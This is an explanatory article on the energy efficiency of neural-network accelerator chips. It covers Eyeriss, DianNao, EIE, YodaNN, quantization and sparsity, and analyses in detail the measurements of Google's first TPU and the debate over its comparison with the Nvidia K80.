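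Arithmetic took less than 10% of the power in MIT's *Eyeriss* chip. Moving and storing data on the chip took up to 45%, and the clock network also used a large share. According to MIT's project page, the chip is ten times as energy-efficient as mobile GPUs.

The 278 milliwatts cover the chip but not the DRAM beside it. Chen also reports 15.4 megabytes of DRAM traffic for a batch of four images. At the 20 to 40 pJ per bit that Horowitz's figures imply, including the DRAM would raise the energy for these layers by only 0.6 to 1.2 mJ per image, or 8% to 15%.

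Leaving out the fully connected layers makes a much bigger difference. They hold 58.6 million weights, at 16 bits each. Reading these once from DRAM takes 19 mJ at Horowitz's lower figure, more than twice the energy the chip used for all the convolutional layers. A batch of four would reduce this to about 5 mJ per image.

Eyeriss's energy efficiency also depends on the network. On the convolutional layers of VGG-16, the chip processed 0.7 images per second at 236 milliwatts, or about 340 millijoules per image. That is 42 times the energy it used on AlexNet, for 23 times the arithmetic. Chen explains that the chip must process the large feature maps in VGG-16's early layers in many separate passes, and loses time at the start of each one.

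### The DianNao family

A group centred on the Chinese Academy of Sciences designed a series of accelerators called DianNao. The first had 256 multipliers for 16-bit numbers and small separate buffers for inputs, weights and outputs. In simulation, it used 21 times less energy than a CPU core with instructions that process eight 16-bit numbers at once. Earlier accelerator studies had reported savings of 500 to 1,000 times, but they had left out the energy used by main memory (DRAM). Leaving it out for both DianNao and the CPU core increased DianNao's saving more than tenfold. DRAM accounted for over 95% of DianNao's energy, so two later designs tried to do without it.

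DaDianNao stores the weights in embedded DRAM, which is DRAM built on the same chip as the arithmetic units. It holds 2.85 times as much data as SRAM in the same area. Each DaDianNao chip has 36 MB of it, and larger networks use several chips. AlexNet's weights, at 16 bits each, would need four. The chips exchange activations, which in the largest layers are far fewer than the weights.

*Diannao Family* reports that one DaDianNao chip used 330 times less energy than an Nvidia K20M graphics card and ran 21 times as fast, averaged over a sample of very large layers. A system of 64 chips used 150 times less energy than the card and ran 450 times as fast. The larger system saves less energy because it is only 21 times as fast as one chip, so each of its chips does about a third as much work while still drawing power. Lecture notes from the University of Utah say each chip uses 16 watts, half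 of it for the links to other chips.

These results come from simulation and a chip layout, and the baseline was weak. DaDianNao's peak speed is 5.6 trillion operations per second, only 1.6 times the K20M graphics card's 3.5 trillion. For DaDianNao to be 21 times as fast in practice, the graphics card must have run at about 7% of its peak or less. Much of the 330-fold energy saving therefore reflects the graphics card's low utilisation.

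ShiDianNao is a smaller chip designed to sit next to a camera sensor and process images before they reach DRAM. It keeps the entire network in SRAM and is output-stationary, with 64 elements that pass input values to their neighbours. *An Accelerator for High Efficient Vision Processing* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2017) reports that it used 54 times less energy than DianNao on ten image networks. *Diannao Family* reports a factor of 60 for an earlier version of the design.

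The designers compared ShiDianNao with a DianNao that they had scaled down to 64 multipliers, half the buffer size and a quarter of the memory bandwidth. When they also compared it with a version of this DianNao whose main memory used no energy, ShiDianNao's advantage fell to 1.41 times. Avoiding DRAM thus accounts for a factor of about 39, and everything else, including the better dataflow, accounts for 1.41.

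The method works only if the network's weights fit in the chip's memory. The largest of the ten networks had 118 KB of weights, and the chip has 300 KB of memory for them. AlexNet at 16 bits would need 122 MB. The small networks also explain the other main result of Du and colleagues, a 3,700-fold energy saving over the K20M GPU. ShiDianNao ran 29 times as fast as the K20M even though its peak speed is 18 times lower. The K20M must have been running at about 0.2% of its peak, because networks this small cannot keep its 2,496 arithmetic units busy.

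### Storing and computing with narrower numbers

Quantization replaces each number with the nearest multiple of a fixed step. Suppose a layer's weights lie between −1.27 and 1.27. With a step of 0.01, every weight becomes a whole number from −127 to 127, which fits in 8 bits. Take the weights 0.834 and −0.271 and the inputs 1.204 and 0.558, with the same step for both:

exact: 0.834 × 1.204 − 0.271 × 0.558 = 0.853

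8-bit: (83 × 120 − 27 × 56) × 0.01 × 0.01 = 8,448 × 0.0001 = 0.845

The chip does all the multiplying and adding with integers and applies the steps once at the end. The error here is 1%. With 4 bits, the weights can take only the values −7 to 7 and need a step of about 0.18. If the inputs range from 0 to 2.55, their step is 0.17, and the calculation becomes

4-bit: (5 × 7 − 1 × 3) × 0.181 × 0.17 = 0.987

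which is off by 16%. A network can tolerate many such errors, because they partly cancel in sums of thousands of products and because only the ranking of the final scores matters. But the errors also accumulate from layer to layer.

Measured accuracy depends on how the numbers are narrowed as well as on their width. Han and colleagues tested AlexNet with fixed-point numbers, which are integers with an implied step size. With 32-bit floating point, the correct label was among the network's five best guesses for 80.3% of images. This fell to 79.8% with 16-bit fixed point and 53% with 8-bit. They judged 8 bits unusable and designed their chip for 16-bit arithmetic.

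Other groups got much better results with fewer bits. *YodaNN* (Andri, Cavigelli and colleagues, 2016) cites a software tool that cut two small networks to 4 bits, with accuracy losses of less than 0.3 and 2 percentage points respectively. It also cites a version of AlexNet with 1-bit weights, which can take only two values, that reached 80.2% accuracy. This binary network probably beat the 53% reached at 8 bits because it adapted to its coarse weights during training and rescaled every output channel by the average size of the original weights.

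BinaryConnect, the training method for binary weights, keeps a full-precision copy of every weight. It replaces each weight with +1 or −1 when it runs an example through the network and calculates the corrections, but it applies the corrections to the full-precision copy. Many small corrections can therefore add up until a weight changes sign. After training, the network needs only the signs.

Binary weights remove multiplication from inference, since multiplying by −1 only flips the sign of the input. They also need a sixteenth of the memory of 16-bit weights. Some researchers made the inputs binary too, so each multiplication became a single logic operation. With both binary, AlexNet's accuracy fell to 69.2%, although a later training method raised it to 81%.

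### YodaNN and the cost of getting data onto the chip

YodaNN, from ETH Zurich and the University of Bologna, combines binary weights with 12-bit activations. Andri and colleagues compared a small version with an otherwise similar design that used 12-bit weights. At the same voltage, binary weights cut the power of the core, the part of the chip that does the computing, from 185 to 39 milliwatts. Operations per joule rose by a factor of 5.1.

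The design also saved energy by running at a lower voltage. Ordinary SRAM in this 65 nm process fails below 0.8 volts, so the designers built the memory from a different kind of circuit that works at lower voltages, and ran the core at 0.6 volts. At that voltage the full-sized design reached 61 trillion operations per joule, or 0.016 pJ per operation, but its speed fell from 1.5 trillion operations per second to 55 billion.

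The figure covers only the core. YodaNN has little memory, so activations constantly stream in and out through its pins. At 0.6 volts, the small version's core drew 0.26 milliwatts, while the whole chip drew 15.5. At 1.2 volts, binary weights raised operations per joule by a factor of 5.1 for the core alone, but only 1.45 with the pins included. The full-sized design at 1.2 volts achieved 2.8 trillion operations per joule with 7 × 7 filters and 0.86 trillion with the 3 × 3 filters that most later networks use. Any external DRAM would use additional energy.

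All of these figures come from simulations of a finished layout, with the power of the connections estimated from other chips. The core was also less efficient on real networks, averaging 14 trillion operations per joule on AlexNet's convolutional layers. This was less than a quarter of its peak, mainly because a colour picture has only three channels, so the first layer left most of the hardware idle.

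### Skipping zeros

Zeros occur among both the activations and the weights. ReLU, a common non-linear function, replaces negative activations with zero. Chen found that almost 40% of the inputs to AlexNet's second convolutional layer were zero, rising to about 75% in the fifth. The positions of these zeros change with every image. Designers can also create zeros among the weights by pruning, which removes the least important weights, usually the smallest, and then retrains the network so that the others compensate. Pruned weights are zero for every input.

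Eyeriss uses the zeros among the activations in two ways. When a processing element receives a zero input, it doesn't read the weight and leaves its multiplier off, which reduces the element's power by 45% but doesn't shorten the step. The chip also compresses activations before sending them to DRAM. It replaces each run of up to 31 zeros with a 5-bit count, followed by the next non-zero value in 16 bits. This cut the DRAM traffic for activations by nearly 30% in the first layer and nearly 75% in the fifth.

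To save time as well as energy, a chip has to go straight from one non-zero number to the next. The Efficient Inference Engine (EIE), which Han and colleagues designed at Stanford in 2016, does this for fully connected layers. It runs networks compressed with a method called Deep Compression. Pruning leaves between 4% and 25% of the weights in each layer, and each remaining weight is stored as a 4-bit code that refers to a table of 16 shared values.

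EIE stores each column of the weight matrix as a list of non-zero codes, together with the number of zeros before each one. A column with two zeros, a 1, a 2, eighteen zeros and a 3 becomes

values: 1, 2, 0, 3

zeros before each: 2, 0, 15, 2

The count has only 4 bits and can't exceed 15, so the long gap needs an extra zero as padding. The rows of the matrix are spread over 64 processing elements. The computation then goes as follows:

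1. A detector finds the next non-zero activation and sends it, with its position j, to all the elements.
2. Each element looks up where its share of column j begins and ends.
3. It reads the entries in that range, eight at a time, and turns each 4-bit code into a 16-bit weight by means of the table.
4. It multiplies the weight by the activation and adds the product to the right output, whose row number it gets by adding up the zero counts.

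Columns that would meet a zero activation never leave memory. Together, the two kinds of zero remove about 97% of the operations.

In simulation, EIE ran AlexNet's fully connected layers 18,800 times per second at about 0.6 watts, or 31 microjoules per image. Reading the original 32-bit weights of those layers from DRAM would take 38 millijoules at Horowitz's lower figure for DRAM energy, about 1,200 times as much. Across nine layers from three networks, EIE used on average 24,000 times less energy than an Intel desktop processor and 3,400 times less than an Nvidia Titan X graphics card. Han and colleagues attribute the savings to on-chip memory instead of DRAM (120 times), fewer weights (10 times), narrower weights (8 times) and skipped activations (3 times).

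For these comparisons, the CPU and GPU ran the uncompressed networks one input at a time. Han and colleagues chose this setting because EIE is meant for applications that can't wait for a batch to fill. They also timed batches of 64, which made the Titan X GPU 25 times as fast on AlexNet's fully connected layers, at 35 microseconds per image compared with EIE's 52. If the GPU's power stayed about the same, batching would reduce EIE's energy advantage over it from 3,400 times to roughly 140 times.

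### Why irregular sparsity is hard to exploit

The same timings show that general-purpose hardware handles scattered zeros badly. In one of AlexNet's fully connected layers, pruning removes 91% of the weights. The Titan X should then run the layer 9 to 11 times as fast, but for a single input it was only 3.7 times as fast. In batches of 64, the pruned layer took almost six times as long as the full one.

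GPUs work best on numbers that lie side by side in memory. After pruning, the non-zero weights lie in unpredictable places, so the processor has to read an index for each weight and then fetch the matching input. Some rows also have more weights left than others, so the units that finish early have to wait.

EIE reduces these problems but doesn't remove them. Each element keeps a queue of up to eight activations, so it can run ahead of or behind its neighbours. Without a proper queue, about half of all cycles were idle. Han, Liu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Retrospective* that the indices still add a lot of overhead, since EIE stores a 4-bit index beside every 4-bit weight, and that each element needs a lot of supporting circuitry to perform one multiply-accumulate at a time. They estimate that special hardware is worthwhile when up to half the weights are non-zero, whereas sparse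 software is worthwhile only when far fewer than 1% are.

The main commercial solution was to require zeros in a regular pattern. In Nvidia's 2:4 format, at least two weights in every group of four must be zero. The chip then performs exactly two multiplications per group, so all its units finish together. This can at most double the speed, even if the network could work with more than half of its weights removed.

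### The chips on a common scale

Energy per operation doesn't depend on the designers' choice of opponent.

| Chip | Process | Number format | pJ per operation | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeriss | 65 nm | 16-bit | 6.0 | Measured on AlexNet |
| ShiDianNao | 65 nm | 16-bit | 1.7 | Layout, peak speed |
| DaDianNao | 28 nm | 16-bit | 2.9 | Layout, peak speed |
| EIE | 45 nm | 4-bit stored, 16-bit computed | 5.8 | Simulation, peak speed |
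| YodaNN, core at 0.6 V | 65 nm | 1-bit weights, 12-bit activations | 0.016 | Layout, peak speed |
| YodaNN with connections, 1.2 V | 65 nm | 1-bit weights, 12-bit activations | 0.36 | Layout, 7 × 7 filters |

The three chips that use 16-bit numbers are within a factor of four of each other in energy per operation, although their headline savings range from 10 to 3,700 times. Nvidia's K80 needs 54 pJ per operation at peak speed, about 9 to 32 times as much as these chips. Part of that gap comes from their use of 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit floating point. The comparison also favours Eyeriss and ShiDianNao because their figures exclude DRAM, while the K80's power rating includes its memory.

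EIE uses about as much energy per operation as Eyeriss, even though it is built on a newer process. Its advantage comes from performing far fewer operations than an uncompressed network would need. Averaged over the operations the uncompressed network would need, its energy use is 0.2 pJ per operation.

### Analogue computing inside the memory

A more radical proposal was to stop fetching weights altogether and let the memory do the multiplying. The weights become the conductances of tiny resistors in a grid. The chip applies the inputs as voltages along the rows, and each resistor passes a current equal to its voltage times its conductance. The currents in a column flow into the same wire and add up, so the column performs a whole series of multiply-accumulates in one step:

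I_j = Σ_i G_ij × V_i

Here V_i is the voltage on row i, G_ij is the conductance where row i meets column j, and I_j is the current from column j. Memristors, devices that keep the resistance a circuit sets, are one candidate for the resistors.

The difficulty is that the rest of the network is digital, so the chip must convert every input to a voltage and every output current back to a number. The sum of 128 products of 8-bit numbers can need 23 bits, and the energy an analogue-to-digital converter uses rises steeply with its precision. A larger grid needs fewer conversions per multiplication, but its sums can need more bits. Designers therefore settled for low precision or split each number over several columns, which requires more conversions. Resistance also varies from one resistor to the next and drifts over time.

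Early results did not show a clear gain. Andri and colleagues cite one memristor design at 380 billion operations per joule, or 2.6 pJ per operation, which is in the same range as the digital 16-bit chips.

### What became standard

Every major accelerator on sale in 2025 and 2026 relies on data reuse, with large on-chip memories and arrays that pass numbers between arithmetic units. Narrow numbers are just as common, and are now narrower than most designers in 2016 expected. Google's Ironwood chip (2025) computes with 8-bit floating-point numbers. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, its main data-centre product in 2025, and their 2026 successor, Rubin, can use numbers as narrow as 4 bits, with a separate scale for each small block of values. These scales limit the errors that a single fixed step size can cause.

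EIE's combination of 4-bit weights and 16-bit arithmetic is also in use again, mostly in software. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, produce text one word or word fragment at a time. For a single user, each step multiplies large weight matrices by one list of activations, as in EIE's fully connected layers, and reading the weights limits the speed. *Retrospective* lists several popular programs that store such models with 4-bit weights and expand them before computing. These programs use evenly spaced values instead of EIE's table because evenly spaced values are simpler to decode.

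Keeping all the weights on the chip has been harder to extend to larger networks. Han and colleagues name Cerebras, which builds processors the size of a whole silicon wafer, as a commercial attempt. They note that the approach suits image networks, but that language models with 10 to 100 billion weights are difficult to fit in SRAM. Even at 4 bits each, 10 billion weights take up 5 GB, more than 100 times the capacity of a DaDianNao chip.

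Zero-skipping is used mainly in small devices. Samsung's phone processors skip zero activations, and a camera chip from Ambarella supports irregular weight sparsity. In data centres, the 2:4 format is the best-known form of zero-skipping, and few chips exploit fully irregular zeros. Binary weights and analogue in-memory computing have not become standard in either setting.

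## Google's first Tensor Processing Unit: design and measurements

Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) went into the company's data centres in 2015. It relies on data reuse and 8-bit numbers, but it doesn't skip zeros because its designers had no time to add the necessary circuits. Most research chips of those years existed only as simulations or layouts, but the TPU ran Google's own services. In 2017, its designers published measurements comparing it with the CPU and GPU that the company had been using.

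According to Jouppi and colleagues, Google had discussed special hardware since 2006, but the few programs that could have used it ran at almost no cost on spare capacity in its data centres. In 2013 a projection of the demand for voice search led Google to buy GPUs for training and start designing a chip for inference, aiming for ten times the performance of GPUs at the same cost. The engineers first tried FPGAs, found them slower than GPUs, and switched to a custom chip. They designed, built and deployed it in 15 months.

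### The parts of the chip

The TPU sits on a card that fits into a disk slot of an existing server. This server, the host, runs the rest of the application and sends the TPU its inputs and instructions. One server can hold four TPUs.

The largest computing part is the matrix unit, a grid of 256 × 256 cells. Each cell performs one 8-bit multiply-accumulate per clock cycle, and the clock runs at 700 MHz. Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017), in *In-Data Center Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, a conference talk on the chip, derive its peak speed from these numbers:

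256 × 256 cells × 2 operations × 700 million cycles per second ≈ 92 trillion operations per second

The matrix unit has 65,536 multipliers, compared with 2,496 in a K80 processor, though the K80's multipliers operate on 32-bit floating-point numbers. The TPU can also handle 16-bit numbers, but it runs at half speed if either the weights or the activations are 16-bit, and at quarter speed if both are.

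The chip's 28 MiB of memory consists of a 24 MiB buffer for activations and 4 MiB of accumulators, which collect the sums from the matrix unit. None of Google's six test applications needs more than 14 MiB of the buffer, so their activations can stay on the chip between layers. The weights come from 8 GiB of DRAM on the card, which delivers 34 billion bytes per second.

Memory buffers cover 37% of the chip and computing circuits 30%. Control logic covers 2%, a far smaller share than in a CPU or GPU. The TPU needs little control logic because it has only about a dozen instructions, and a single one can start millions of operations. A 12-byte multiply instruction for a batch of 200 inputs starts 200 × 65,536 multiply-accumulates, or about 13 million, compared with 64 for the 4 × 4 matrix instruction on Nvidia's GPUs.

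### One multiplication through the systolic array

The matrix unit is a systolic array, a grid of simple cells in which numbers move to a neighbouring cell at every clock cycle. Researchers proposed the idea in the 1970s. Each cell in the TPU's array holds one weight, a design called weight-stationary. Inputs move from left to right, and partial sums move down.

A two-by-two array shows the steps. Its top row holds the weights 1 and 2, and its bottom row holds 3 and 4. The inputs are 5 and 6, so the outputs should be 5 × 1 + 6 × 3 = 23 and 5 × 2 + 6 × 4 = 34. The 5 enters the top row in cycle 1, and the 6 enters the bottom row in cycle 2.

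| Cycle | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 1 = 5 | idle | idle | idle |
| 2 | next input list | 5 × 2 = 10 | 6 × 3 + 5 = 23 | idle |
| 3 | later input list | next input list | next input list | 6 × 4 + 10 = 34 |

By cycle 2, the top-left cell has passed its input, 5, to the right and its product down as a partial sum. The 6 is delayed by one cycle so that it reaches the bottom-left cell at the same time as the partial sum that its product is added to. Each finished sum passes from the bottom of its column into an accumulator. The next list of inputs follows immediately, so every cell is busy after the first few cycles.

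The real array does the same with 256 rows and 256 columns. For a larger layer, the software cuts the weight matrix into 256 × 256 tiles and the accumulators add up the results. While the array works on one tile, the next can be loaded into a second set of weight registers.

For one list of 256 inputs, the array performs 65,536 multiply-accumulates. Without data reuse, each would need four memory accesses, or 262,144 in total. The array reads each input from the buffer once, which takes 256 accesses, and updates 256 sums in the accumulators, which takes at most 512. The weights stay in place for the whole batch, so in a batch of 200 lists, the 65,536 weight reads average about 328 per list. The total is about 1,100 accesses per list, less than 1/200 of the number needed without reuse.

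By Horowitz's 45 nm figures, reading a byte from a 1 MB SRAM takes 12.5 pJ, about forty times the energy of an 8-bit multiply-accumulate. Sharing that read among 256 cells reduces the energy to 0.05 pJ per cell. The input must still travel across the array, but only over the short wires between neighbouring cells. Jouppi (2025), in *Architectures for the AI Era*, says that fetched data is reused more than 100 times and that overhead energy per computation falls more than tenfold.

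### Six applications on three chips

For the 2017 study, Google's engineers chose six applications that represented 95% of the inference on its TPUs. Two were multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which consist only of fully connected layers, and two were convolutional networks (CNNs). The other two were long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which process a sequence, such as a sentence, step by step and pass a state from each step to the next. The six included a network that helps to rank search results, part of Google's translation system and AlphaGo, the program that beat a human champion at Go. In July 2016, MLPs made up 61% of the workload, LSTMs 29% and CNNs 5%, but all nine papers on neural-network accelerators at the leading computer-architecture conference that year dealt with CNNs.

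The engineers compared the TPU with an 18-core Intel Haswell CPU and one of the two processors on Nvidia's K80 card. All three were in Google's data centres in 2015. The speeds below include the time the host spends communicating with the accelerator.

| Application | TPU compared with CPU | TPU compared with K80 |
|---|---|---|
| MLP0 | 41 times | 16.7 times |
| MLP1 | 18.5 times | 60 times |
| LSTM0 | 3.5 times | 8 times |
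| LSTM1 | 1.2 times | 1.0 times |
| CNN0 | 40.3 times | 25.4 times |
| CNN1 | 71 times | 26.3 times |
| Geometric mean | 14.5 times | 13.2 times |
| Mean weighted by use | 29.2 times | 15.3 times |

The study's headline claim that the TPU is 15 to 30 times as fast as the CPU or GPU comes from the last two rows, but the upper end applies only to the CPU. The geometric mean gives the six applications equal weight, while the weighted mean reflects Google's actual mix. A company running mostly LSTMs would have gained much less. Every author except David Patterson had worked on the TPU, but the paper reports results for every application, including the one in which the TPU was no faster than the K80.

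### The roofline model

The array can perform 92 trillion operations per second only if weights arrive fast enough. The roofline model, which came from scientific computing, expresses this as two limits on a program's speed:

speed ≤ peak speed of the chip

speed ≤ memory bandwidth × operational intensity

Operational intensity is the number of operations a program performs for each byte it fetches from memory. On a graph of speed against operational intensity, the memory bandwidth limit is a rising line and the peak arithmetic speed is a flat one, and together they form the outline of a roof. The two lines meet at the ridge point. Faster arithmetic doesn't help programs to the left of this point, because memory bandwidth limits their speed.

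When calculating operations per byte, Jouppi and colleagues count only the bytes of weights, because the TPU keeps activations on the chip. They put its ridge point at about 1,350 operations per byte, counting each multiply-accumulate as one operation. The peak rate of 92 trillion operations per second counts each multiply-accumulate as two, which would make the ridge point about 2,700.

The TPU's ridge point of about 1,350 multiply-accumulates per byte follows from the size of a tile. A tile has 65,536 one-byte weights, which take 1.93 microseconds to load at 34 billion bytes per second. The clock ticks about 1,350 times while a tile loads, and the array can accept a new list of inputs at each tick. A program with fewer than about 1,350 lists for each tile therefore leaves the array idle for part of the time the next tile is loading. The ridge points of the CPU and the K80 are 13 and 9 multiply-accumulates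 per byte, because these chips can do much less arithmetic relative to their memory bandwidth.

The intensity of a fully connected layer equals the batch size. MLP0 runs in batches of 200, enough to keep the array busy for 200 of every 1,350 cycles, or 15% of the time. LSTMs apply the same weights at every step of a sequence, so in principle the chip could fetch them once and reuse them. But LSTM0 has 52 million weights, and the TPU's on-chip queue for incoming weights holds only four tiles, about 262,000 weights, so the chip has to fetch them again at each step. CNNs use each weight at many positions in an image, so they reach far higher intensities even with small batches.

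| Application | Multiply-accumulates per weight byte | Roofline limit (trillion operations/s) | Measured speed (trillion operations/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP0 | 200 | 13.6 | 12.3 |
| MLP1 | 168 | 11.4 | 9.7 |
| LSTM0 | 64 | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| LSTM1 | 96 | 6.5 | 2.8 |
| CNN0 | 2,888 | 92 | 86.0 |
| CNN1 | 1,750 | 92 | 14.1 |

Memory bandwidth limits the two MLPs and the two LSTMs, which together made up 90% of the workload. Three of the four come within about 15% of the limit. LSTM1 falls further short, and much of its shortfall comes from the size of the tiles. One of its matrices measures 600 × 600 and needs nine tiles of 256 × 256 weights. Together the tiles have room for 768 × 768 weights, so 39% of what the chip loads for this matrix is padding. With a 512 × 512 array, the same matrix would fit in four tiles, but each would take four times as long to load, and the total time would rise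 from 18 to 32 microseconds.

CNN1 runs at only 15% of the chip's peak speed despite its high average intensity, partly because a few low-intensity layers take up much of the time. Four of its 89 layers are fully connected and perform only 32 multiply-accumulates per byte, and loading their weights takes about 35% of all cycles. Some of its convolutional layers also have too few channels to fill the array, so only about half the cells hold useful weights even when the array is working.

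On average the TPU ran at 21.4 trillion operations per second, 23% of its peak. That was still nearly eight times the K80 processor's peak speed. The multipliers were small and used little energy, so the designers could accept leaving most of them idle.

The engineers also modelled changes to the design. Four times the memory bandwidth would have made the applications three times as fast on average, while a clock four times as fast would have made little difference. With GDDR5, the type of memory on the K80, the TPU would have had more than five times the bandwidth and run 1.9 to 3.2 times as fast, after allowing for the host. The new memory would have added about 10 watts per chip. The designers said they could have included it with more than 15 months to work on the chip.

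### Seven milliseconds

Larger batches would have raised the operational intensity of the MLPs, but MLP0 had to respond within 7 milliseconds, which limited its batch size. The developers of LSTM1 set a response limit of 10 milliseconds in 2014 and reduced it to 7 when they moved the application to the TPU.

| Chip | Inferences per second near the 7 ms limit | Highest measured | Share of the highest |
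|---|---|---|---|
| CPU | 5,482 | 13,194 | 42% |
| K80 | 13,461 | 36,465 | 37% |
| TPU | 225,000 | 280,000 | 80% |

On MLP0 the TPU handled 41 times as many requests as the CPU and 17 times as many as the K80. Without the response-time limit, the ratios would have been 21 and 8, so about half of the TPU's advantage on this application comes from the limit. The results may slightly understate the K80's throughput, because the source table lists only two batch sizes for it. Batches of 16 took 6.7 milliseconds and batches of 64 took 8.3, so a size in between might have met the limit with higher throughput.

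The TPU gives up less throughput to meet the response-time limit, partly because its timing is predictable. A CPU uses caches, predicts which instructions will come next and switches between tasks. These features make it faster on average but do little for the slowest 1% of requests, which determine whether an application meets its limit. The TPU has none of these features and runs one program at a time in a fixed order.

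### Performance per watt, with and without the host

Google doesn't publish what it pays for chips, so the study uses performance per watt as a stand-in for performance per dollar. It reports this figure both with and without the host server's power.

| Comparison | Host counted | Host left out |
|---|---|---|
| TPU server and CPU server | 17 to 34 times | 41 to 83 times |
| TPU server and K80 server | 14 to 16 times | 25 to 29 times |
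| K80 server and CPU server | 1.2 to 2.1 times | 1.7 to 2.9 times |

In each range, the lower figure for the TPU against the CPU uses the geometric mean of speeds and the higher one the weighted mean. Both versions follow from the servers' power ratings. The CPU server has two processors and a rating of 504 watts. With four TPUs added, the rating is 861 watts. Each TPU is 14.5 times as fast as a CPU by the geometric mean, so

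host counted: (4 × 14.5 ÷ 861) ÷ (2 ÷ 504) ≈ 17

host left out: (4 × 14.5 ÷ 357) ÷ (2 ÷ 504) ≈ 41

The host accounts for 59% of the TPU server's power rating, so leaving it out more than doubles the TPU's performance per watt. The host accounts for only 27% of the 1,838-watt rating of the K80 server, which has eight GPU processors. Leaving out the host therefore raises the K80's performance per watt by less, which widens the gap between the two.

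Google justified building the chip with the comparison that excludes the host server's power, which made sense for a company adding cards to servers it already owned. But a TPU can't work without a host, and this comparison counts all of the CPU server's power while leaving out the power of the TPU's host. The lower range, which includes the host, is therefore the better measure of how much electricity an inference takes. The study's summary gives the higher range, as "30X - 80X".

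Power ratings also differ from actual consumption. In the data centres, busy TPU servers drew 384 watts and busy CPU servers drew 455, so the host evidently did less work when TPUs took over the arithmetic. If these figures replaced the ratings, the TPU server would deliver 34 to 69 times the CPU server's performance per watt, even with the host's power included.

### Energy per operation, and at partial load

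A busy TPU drew about 40 watts, which gives these energies per operation:

at peak: 40 W ÷ 92 trillion operations/s = 0.43 pJ

on CNN0: 40 W ÷ 86 trillion operations/s = 0.47 pJ

on LSTM1: 40 W ÷ 2.8 trillion operations/s = 14 pJ

The 14 pJ for LSTM1 is based on the 40 watts that the engineers measured on CNN0. The chip probably draws somewhat less on LSTM1, where it mostly waits for weights. An idle TPU uses 28 watts, which would give 10 pJ, so the true value should lie between 10 and 14 pJ. The chip therefore needs 20 to 30 times as much energy per operation on LSTM1 as on CNN0. Including the host's share raises the power on CNN0 to 118 watts per TPU and the energy to 1.4 pJ per operation.

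At peak speed the TPU uses 0.43 pJ per operation, and by Horowitz's estimates about a third of that goes to arithmetic. An 8-bit multiply-accumulate, which counts as two operations, takes 0.3 pJ at 45 nm, or 0.15 pJ per operation. By the same method, arithmetic took about 4% of the K80's energy. Eyeriss, ShiDianNao and DaDianNao use 1.7 to 6 pJ per operation, but with 16-bit numbers. At 16 bits the TPU runs at a quarter of its 8-bit speed, so if its power stayed the same it would need 1.7 pJ per operation, as much as ShiDianNao.

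All these figures are for a chip under full load, but a study that the Google engineers cite found servers completely busy less than 10% of the time. A machine is energy-proportional if its power rises and falls with the amount of work. On CNN0 at 10% load, the Haswell CPU used 56% of its full power, the K80 66% and the TPU 88%. On LSTM1 at the same load, the TPU used 94%. At 10% load on CNN0, the TPU therefore needs about 4.1 pJ per operation, almost nine times as much as at full load. The engineers blame the TPU's high power use at low load on the short schedule, which left no time for many energy-saving features.

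When the TPUs ran CNN0 at full speed, the host used 69% of its full power to feed them. A server with four TPUs still used less than 20% more power than the CPU server alone, and it ran CNN0 80 times as fast.

### The dispute over the K80

When Google published its results in April 2017, the K80's design, called Kepler, was two generations behind Nvidia's current one. The Next Platform's *Does Google’s TPU Investment Make Sense Going Forward?* pointed this out and judged the comparison not quite fair to GPUs, but accepted that Google must have had the K80 in mind when it decided to build the TPU. Ian Buck, Nvidia's head of accelerated computing, told the site that the company had designed Kepler in 2009, which was three years before AlexNet.

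Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, replied in a blog post. He agreed with Google that practical AI needs accelerators, Hexus reported, but wanted a comparison with the newer P40. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Pits Tesla P40 Inference GPU Against Google’s TPU* reported Nvidia's claim that the P40 could beat the TPU. From the same reply, however, DV Hardware's *NVIDIA CEO responds to Google TPU performance claims* reported that the TPU was still almost twice as fast and used about a quarter of the power, although it could only do inference and the P40 could also train networks.

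The peak speeds are consistent with DV Hardware's reading. The P40 performs 47 trillion 8-bit operations per second and is rated at 250 watts, which works out to 5.3 pJ per operation. The TPU, rated at 75 watts, uses 0.8 pJ per operation, even though its 28 nm process is older than the P40's 16 nm. But peak speed matters little for MLPs and LSTMs, which depend on memory bandwidth, so Nvidia could have been right about delivered speed even though the TPU had the higher peak speed.

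Jouppi and colleagues had anticipated the objection that they should have compared the TPU with a newer GPU than the K80. The P40 was not available in early 2015, and nobody knew how much of its peak performance it could deliver within 7 milliseconds. They excluded Nvidia's Maxwell GPUs because these lacked the memory error protection that Google required in its servers. Cloud companies were still choosing K80s for new services in September 2016. They also argued that a comparison with newer GPUs should include a TPU with better memory.

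Google had also switched off the K80's Boost mode, which raises its clock speed, because the extra heat would have forced it to put fewer cards in each server. With Boost mode on, the K80 ran LSTM1 1.4 times as fast but drew 1.3 times the power, so performance per watt hardly changed.

The K80 was a fair comparison for deciding what Google should put in its servers in 2015, but it is a poor guide to how much a specialised chip gains over GPUs in general. Part of the TPU's lead came from using 8-bit integers, while the K80 computed in 32-bit floating point. GPU makers could also adopt 8-bit integers, as they did in the P40, which at peak performs ten times as many operations per joule as the K80 did in Google's servers.

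The CPU was also at a disadvantage, because Google's engineers ran it in floating point. Writing 8-bit code for it took a lot of work, and they did so for only one of the six applications, which then ran about 3.5 times as fast. If the others had gained as much, the TPU's performance per watt, excluding the host's power, would have been 12–24 times the CPU's instead of 41–83 times.

### How far to specialise

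At peak speed and busy power, the Haswell CPU used 112 pJ per operation, the K80 GPU 35 pJ, and the TPU 0.43 pJ. Microsoft's Catapult, an FPGA board from the same year, used about 16 pJ. These differences are only partly due to specialisation, because the number formats also differ, from 32-bit floating point down to 8-bit integers. Each step from CPU to TPU also reduced flexibility: a programmer can run anything on a CPU, has to write hardware descriptions for an FPGA, and can use the TPU only for programs made up mostly of matrix multiplications.

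The TPU could have been even more specialised. Jouppi recalls proposing a fixed convolution unit that would have been more efficient for image recognition, but the idea was dropped after a day. Network designers kept changing the size and type of their convolutions, and a fixed unit would have suited only some of them. Image recognition also shrank to a small part of Google's workload within a couple of years. Jouppi concludes that it was better to give up the last 10% to 20% of efficiency than to own a chip that might be obsolete after a year. Google plans on more than a year to design a chip, more than a year to deploy it and at least six years of use, so its engineers have to guess what networks will look like two to eight years ahead. They expect those networks to use matrix arithmetic.

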